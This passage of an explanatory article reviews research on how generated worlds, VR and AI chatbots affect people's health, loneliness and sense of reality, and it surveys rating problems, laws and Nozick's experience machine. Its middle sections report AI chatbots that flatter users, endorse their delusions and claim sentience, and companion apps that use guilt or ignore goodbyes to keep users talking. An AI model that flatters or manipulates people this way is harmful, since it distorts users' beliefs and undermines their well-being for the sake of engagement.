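| Ease of use, out of 100 | 54.7 | 73.9 |
| Well-being, out of 7 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

Researchers often label a simulator sickness score above 20 as bad, but that label comes mainly from studies of military simulators, and the scale runs to about 236. The questionnaire includes symptoms such as headache and tired eyes, which explains why people at an ordinary desk scored above zero.

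Eye fatigue improved faster over the week in the headset than at the desk. Sickness scores also fell slightly, but the difference in trend between the headset and the desk was not statistically significant. Some people noticed effects after taking the headset off. One had blurred vision while driving home on the first day, another felt dizzy and sleepy for about two hours, and a third sometimes felt over the weekend as if she was still wearing the headset. Only three of the 16 preferred working in the headset, though several liked being cut off from distractions.

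Biener and colleagues deliberately modeled the virtual office on a plain desk with a low-resolution screen, so these results don't represent the best that headsets can do. But the test was easier than a game in one respect, because participants sat still in front of a virtual screen, while games often move the player through the scenery. The eyes then register movement that the inner ear doesn't, and this mismatch is a common explanation for motion sickness in virtual reality.

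A review by Dimitrios Saredakis and colleagues (2020) supports this concern. It pooled 55 headset studies and found an average sickness score of 28, with higher scores for games than for other kinds of content. Results vary widely between experiments. In *Immersive virtual reality during gait rehabilitation increases walking speed and motivation*, healthy people on a treadmill had more nausea with a headset than with a monitor, but their symptoms weren't severe. *Embodiment Is Related to Better Performance on a Brain–Computer Interface* found no significant difference between a headset and a screen in a small test where people controlled a computer with brain signals.

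### Treating fear, trauma and pain

Virtual reality can provoke real feelings, and exposure therapy makes use of this. A therapist helps a patient face a feared situation in small steps until the fear weakens. A patient who fears heights might start on a virtual first floor and move up once it no longer frightens them. In the setup shown by Neurotorium, an educational site about the brain, the therapist can follow the patient's view on a separate screen.

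Emily Carl and colleagues (2019) pooled 30 randomized trials of this treatment for phobias and other anxiety-related disorders, with 1,057 participants. They measured its effect in standard deviations:

$$g = \frac{\text{average improvement with treatment} - \text{average improvement without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The effect size, $g$, was 0.90 when patients treated with virtual reality were compared with people on a waiting list. If improvement is normally distributed, the average treated patient did better than about 82% of those still waiting. The difference between virtual exposure and exposure to the real situation was close to zero. The advantage of virtual reality is mostly practical, since a therapist can repeat a virtual flight ten times in an afternoon without paying for plane tickets.

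The results for trauma are weaker. A 2019 review by Oswald Kothgassner and colleagues found that virtual exposure reduced post-traumatic stress more than a waiting list did, but not significantly more than other active treatments. In a 2016 trial with 162 American soldiers, Greg Reger and colleagues found that, three and six months after treatment, ordinary exposure therapy, in which patients recall the event aloud, had worked better than the virtual version.

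Some programs need less help from a therapist. In *Automated virtual reality therapy to treat agoraphobic avoidance and distress*, Freeman, Lambe and colleagues (2022) tested one for patients with psychosis who found it hard to go outside. A virtual coach guided them through simulations of everyday places, such as a café and a bus. After six weeks, they had improved slightly more on average than patients who received only their usual care, and the most severely affected patients had gained the most.

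Virtual reality can also relieve pain, probably in part because an absorbing scene leaves less attention for it. Brian Mallari and colleagues (2019) reviewed 20 studies in adults and found good support for using virtual reality during painful procedures, such as changing the dressing on a burn, but too little evidence that it gives lasting relief from chronic pain. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized a headset program for chronic lower back pain after an eight-week trial with 179 people. Pain fell by more than 30% for 66% of those who used the program, compared with 41% of those given a simpler headset program.

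### What should carry over to generated worlds

The findings on physical discomfort should carry over best to generated worlds, because headset weight and mismatched motion don't depend on how the scenery was made. In a headset, current world models would probably make people feel worse than ordinary virtual reality does. The headset system built by Xie and colleagues responded far more slowly, and a picture that lags behind the head is a well-known cause of sickness. But most people use generated worlds on a flat screen, where the headset findings hardly apply.

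Playing late at night in an exciting generated world probably interferes with sleep too, since the effect is unlikely to depend on whether a game engine or a video model draws the world.

Some people will probably also lose control of their use of generated worlds, but nobody can predict how many from existing prevalence figures. Those figures come from games with ranks, rewards and teammates who expect each other to turn up. Today's generated worlds have little of this, and their short sessions and high prices make heavy use difficult. Developers could add rewards, and sessions will get longer and cheaper as the technology improves.

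The reassuring results on playing time transfer less well to generated worlds. Vuorre and colleagues estimated that each extra daily hour of play changes mood by an average of 0.03 points, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between games. If that is right, about 95% of similar games would have an effect between −0.19 and +0.25 points, too small for most players to notice. But this range applies only to games like the seven in the study, and a world that is made for one person and converses with them may not be similar enough.

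It is harder to guess whether generated worlds would cause more derealization. A house that changes while the player looks away might make the real world seem less solid afterwards. But the changes might also keep reminding the player that the house is fake, which would weaken presence and perhaps the after-effects too. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a generated house that changes or a stable copy in a game engine, with the same headset and frame rate. They would need to measure symptoms before the session, straight afterwards, the next day and a week later.

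The benefits of exposure therapy will carry over to generated worlds only if the therapist keeps control of the scene. A world model could create a patient's street or childhood kitchen in seconds, while an artist would take days. But a therapist who asks for one small spider on the far wall needs exactly that, and the same spider in the same place at next week's session.

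## What changes when a world is made for one person and talks back?

Generated worlds could affect people differently from ordinary games because they can adapt to one person, include characters who converse, and continue indefinitely. The nearest evidence comes from chatbots, social media feeds and existing games. It suggests that chatbots do little to relieve loneliness over several weeks and may slightly increase it. Some people have also developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots, but nobody knows how common this is or to what extent the chatbots caused it.

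### A world that fits one player

Suppose a player stays longer whenever a character praises her. A system that adjusts the world to lengthen her sessions would add praise and drop the characters who argue with her. The fear is that she would then find real people tiring because they sometimes disagree with her.

Companies already adjust games to individual players. In 2017 Su Xue and colleagues at Electronic Arts described a program that changed the difficulty of a mobile game to keep each player from quitting, which increased play by up to 9%. This result doesn't show that the extra play hurt anyone.

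*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tests flattery more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship. The title gives the main result. Random assignment makes flattery the likely cause of the result, but the topics were chosen to invite flattery, so the effect might be weaker in everyday conversation.

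Memory seems to matter less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model every weekday for four weeks, and let the model consult earlier conversations with only some of them. Participants rated its memory at 83.6 out of 100 with this access and 33.0 without. But those whose model had access didn't find it more engaging, and their emotional and social health was no different. Building a world around someone's tastes goes far beyond remembering a few conversations, but the result suggests that the amount of information a system has about someone matters less than what it uses that information for.

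### Do talking characters make people lonelier?

A character who is always available and never bored could take the place of friends, or comfort someone who has none. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

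After adjustment for their starting levels, people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month (regression coefficient 0.03), spent less time with other people (−0.05) and depended more on the chatbot emotionally (0.10). These are the trial's most quoted results, but the researchers didn't randomize how long people used the chatbot. Someone having a bad month may talk to it more because they are lonely.

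The randomized comparisons gave milder results. At equal amounts of use, people in the two voice groups were slightly less lonely than those who typed (−0.04 and −0.03), and people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could choose their own (0.03). Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group also met more people in person, but their broader well-being didn't change.

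This is good evidence that giving up AI caused a small drop in loneliness, though participants knew they had given it up and may have expected to feel better. It is weaker evidence about AI companions, because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. Some reported asking friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. A generated world offers less help with practical tasks, so it might displace different kinds of contact.

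UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a Canadian trial that randomly assigned 296 new university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood more than the journal did, but was no better at reducing loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had briefly met in person first, which may have helped.

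Some results are more favorable to AI. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. This is compatible with the less favorable results if a conversation relieves loneliness for a while but doesn't change how connected someone feels weeks later.

Longer studies have followed people without randomly assigning them to groups. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users spent less time with people in person (β = −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The indirect link between chatbot use and well-being through time with people was only about −0.02. The study measured time with people and well-being in the same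 follow-up survey, so low well-being may have led people to withdraw from others instead. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness when measured with a single question. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling disconnected.

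The trial by Kirk and colleagues also tested warmth by altering the model's internal activity to make it more or less eager for a relationship. Participants who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, but gained nothing in emotional or social health. They also tired of the warmth, whose advantage in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, so a character designed to keep players wouldn't need to be especially affectionate.

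Almost nothing is known about how giving a chatbot a body and a place changes its effects on people. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which 350 students imagined using a chatbot, some of them after watching a video of it as a figure in their own room. Those who watched the video expected more comfort from the chatbot, but also more withdrawal from other people. The students were only predicting how they would feel, and they could be wrong.

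### Characters who agree with everything

Delusions are the most serious harm people have reported. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 accounts that users and relatives had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the belief. Four accounts described a suicide. Because people wrote in specifically to report harm, Morrin and colleagues warn against using the figures to judge how common such cases are or what caused them. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that "AI psychosis" is not a recognized diagnosis.

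*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery, and 21.2% presented the chatbot as sentient. Claims of sentience were more common in longer conversations, though long conversations may lead to such claims as well as result from them. Without logs from unharmed users, it is hard to tell how unusual these rates are.

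A simple calculation shows how agreement can mislead someone who reasons carefully. If each agreement seems $k$ times as likely when a belief is true as when it is false, then after $n$ agreements the odds of the belief are

$$O_n = O_0\,k^n$$

where $O_0$ is the odds at the start. A user who gives an idea a 1% chance and takes $k$ to be 2 will be about 91% sure after ten agreements. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, the correct value of $k$ is 1, and the user should still be at 1%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a formal model of this process and argues that even a perfectly rational user is vulnerable.

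A generated world could agree with a player's false belief and also show images that seem to confirm it. If a player says that the neighbors are spies, the world could show a neighbor at the window with binoculars. Fiction also makes this harder to prevent. A chatbot can follow a rule never to claim to be alive, but a ghost or an android in a story may need to make that claim.

### No closing credits

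Films end, and so do most games with a story. A generated world can always produce another room, so the player gets no obvious moment to stop. The fear is that people will stay longer than they would have chosen to.

Companion apps show how a company might exploit this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a test in which a language model chatted with six apps, said goodbye, and recorded the replies. More than a third of the 1,200 replies used tactics such as guilt or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments with people, such replies produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye. One app, built for well-being, never used these tactics, so talking characters don't have to use them.

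Social media feeds have had no natural stopping point for years. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objects to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. This legal finding is preliminary, and TikTok can still contest it. A 2020 experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues provides better evidence of an effect on users. They paid randomly chosen Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Because these users gave up all of Facebook, including messages from friends, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the endless feed.

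In games, the most studied example is the loot box, a purchase with random contents. In a 2021 analysis, Shaun Garea and colleagues pooled 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.26 between spending on loot boxes and problem gambling. Loot boxes may encourage problem gambling, or problem gamblers may spend more on loot boxes.

Whether a company gains from endless play depends on how it charges. Genie 4's per-second price makes long sessions expensive for a developer who sells a game for a flat fee, while one who charges by the minute or shows advertisements would earn more the longer people stayed.

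### Rating a world before it exists

An age rating describes content that already exists. In the United States, the publisher of a boxed game tells the rating board what the game contains and sends footage of its most extreme scenes. The scenes in a generated world don't exist until someone plays it, and the next player will see different ones, so the publisher has no fixed set from which to pick the most extreme.

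A board could rate the system instead, by testing many sessions. But if testers find nothing unacceptable in $n$ sessions, the true rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean sessions, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. With a million sessions a day, that would mean as many as 300 unacceptable ones daily. The test would also have to start again whenever the developer updated the model.

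Moderation during play is difficult too. A filter can reject a typed request for gore, but a model may generate gore from a harmless request for a battlefield. Checking the video would catch more, but if the check takes 0.2 seconds, the system must either show about five frames before it can react or delay every frame, which makes the controls respond more slowly. The same image, such as a kitchen knife, can also be acceptable in one story and not in another. Other players can report abuse in an online game, but nobody else sees a private world unless the company watches it, which creates a privacy problem.

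Worlds built as scenes and code are easier to rate, because a reviewer can inspect the finished objects and scripts before anyone plays. If players can talk freely with a character, the world becomes hard to rate again, because the reviewer can't read those conversations in advance.

### What Google and the law cover

Google DeepMind says it tested Genie 4 internally for harmful and malicious content, gave it to trusted testers first, and puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in all its video and audio. Google also requires users of Project Genie to be at least 18. The watermark helps people identify clips copied from a world and passed off as real, but it does little for the player, who already knows the world is synthetic. None of these measures deals with emotional dependence.

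Lawmakers have paid more attention to dependence, at least for chatbots and children. The table lists the main rules that could affect generated worlds.

| Rule | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| China's labeling rules | September 1, 2025 | A visible notice at the start of a generated virtual scene, and hidden labels in files |
| New York's companion law | November 5, 2025 | Responses to signs of suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion is an AI |
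| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Disclosure that a companion is an AI, and protocols for suicide and self-harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026, with extra time for some older systems | Machine-readable marks on synthetic media, and notice to people who are talking to an AI |
| California's SB 942 | August 2, 2026 | Hidden marks in media from large AI providers, and a free tool for detecting them |
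| New York's law on minors | January 1, 2027 | Age checks and a ban on 12 categories of chatbot features for minors |
| California's Adam's Law | January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1 | Age checks or child protections for everyone, risk assessments and independent audits |

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, which must include meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Genie 4's characters disappear when the session ends, so they probably don't qualify, but a game that saved its characters' memories might. California exempts game characters only if they stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health, so a character who will talk about anything would not be exempt. For children, Adam's Law also requires protective defaults, including switching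 off lasting memory and push notifications, which would limit personalization and reminders to come back.

New York's law could cause odd problems for fiction. The law firm Fox Rothschild says the bill bans companion features that flatter minors or imply a relationship with them. Read literally, the ban could cover a knight who calls a 15-year-old player his sister. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must also offer a way to verify age without government identification.

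Most of these safeguards on AI companions are for minors. An adult who spends every evening with a generated spouse would get a reminder that the spouse is an AI and, in a crisis, a referral for help.

### Nozick's machine and its critics

Even a world that harmed nobody's mood might be a poor place to spend a life. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experiences mattered, you should plug in for life. Nozick thought most people wouldn't, and concluded that other things matter too. We want to do things, not just feel as if we had done them. We want to be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also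 want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people might refuse mainly because they prefer the life they already have. In a 2010 paper, he reversed the question and asked students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine by mistake and could stay or return to reality. When they were told that their real life was in a prison, 87% chose to stay. When they were told nothing about their real life, 46% stayed, and when they were told that in reality they were rich artists in Monaco, 50% did.

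If the students had valued contact with reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have chosen to leave the machine. Attachment to a familiar life therefore probably explains part of people's reluctance to enter Nozick's machine. But about half the students would have given up the only life they knew for an unknown one because it was real, so reality did matter to them. A player's wish to stay in a generated world is also weak evidence that the world is good for them, since people may want to stay in whatever life they are used to.

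David Chalmers defends virtual life more directly in *Reality+* (2022). He argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data that has effects, and that people can live meaningful lives among them. Nozick's machine runs a script that its occupant mistakes for reality, whereas people in a virtual world can know where they are, make their own choices and meet each other. Chalmers also notes that city dwellers live in largely artificial surroundings, and no one thinks their lives are worthless. He accepts that today's virtual worlds lack much of bodily life.

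His argument fits some generated worlds better than others. A game engine stores a house as data that other things in the world can affect. In a pure video model, a house may no longer exist as data once it has left the context window, and a player who returns gets a new one. It is harder to call that house a real object, or to say that someone built it.

### Alone in the world or with others

Suppose a player promises to meet someone at a virtual bridge every evening. If that someone is another person, they really wait there, and keeping the promise is an act of friendship. In that case, Nozick's complaint that nothing really gets done loses most of its force, because players can help, teach or betray one another. If the player promised a generated character instead, staying away lets nobody down, unless such characters have experiences of their own, which nobody has established.

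A player alone in a generated world can still learn Italian, compose a song or get over a fear of heights, and keep the result. But they don't get an independent response from other people. They may feel loved or admired, but the system could have produced that admiration whatever they did. Li, the Canadian trial's lead author, suggests a related reason why its chatbot didn't relieve loneliness: people also need to give support, not just receive it (UBC Psychology quotes her as calling this possibly "the missing ingredient").

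Sharing a generated world with other people doesn't remove every objection to it. A parent who neglects a child to spend time there does the same wrong whether or not friends are there too. The operator can still manipulate a group of users, or shut down a place they have spent years building.

A world made for one person also gives them less to talk about with others. Someone who reads a novel alone can discuss it with anyone else who has read it. In a 2014 experiment, Gus Cooney, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson showed one member of each group of four a better film than the others saw. After the group talked, that person felt worse than the rest, apparently because the conversation left them out. If everyone had their own excellent world, no one person would be left out in this way, but people would have little in common to discuss. Friends could avoid this by entering the same world together,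 though video models still handle shared worlds badly, or by passing around saved worlds, as people now recommend games.

### An early code of conduct

Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger proposed rules for virtual reality in *Real Virtuality* (2016), before most of these systems existed. They wanted researchers to avoid experiments likely to cause lasting harm and to tell volunteers that immersion might affect them in unknown ways. They also called for long-term studies, public warnings about risks such as depersonalization, and protection for the detailed data headsets collect about people's movements.

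Ethics review and informed consent are now routine in university studies, but they were already standard in psychology, so little of this is due to the code. Headset makers print health warnings and advise breaks. Meta, the largest of them, became less cautious about children in 2023, when it lowered the minimum age for its Quest headsets from 13 to 10, with parental controls. Long-term research has advanced least. Biener and colleagues' study of people doing office work in a headset for a week is still among the longest controlled studies, and companies can release a new world model to the public without running such a study.
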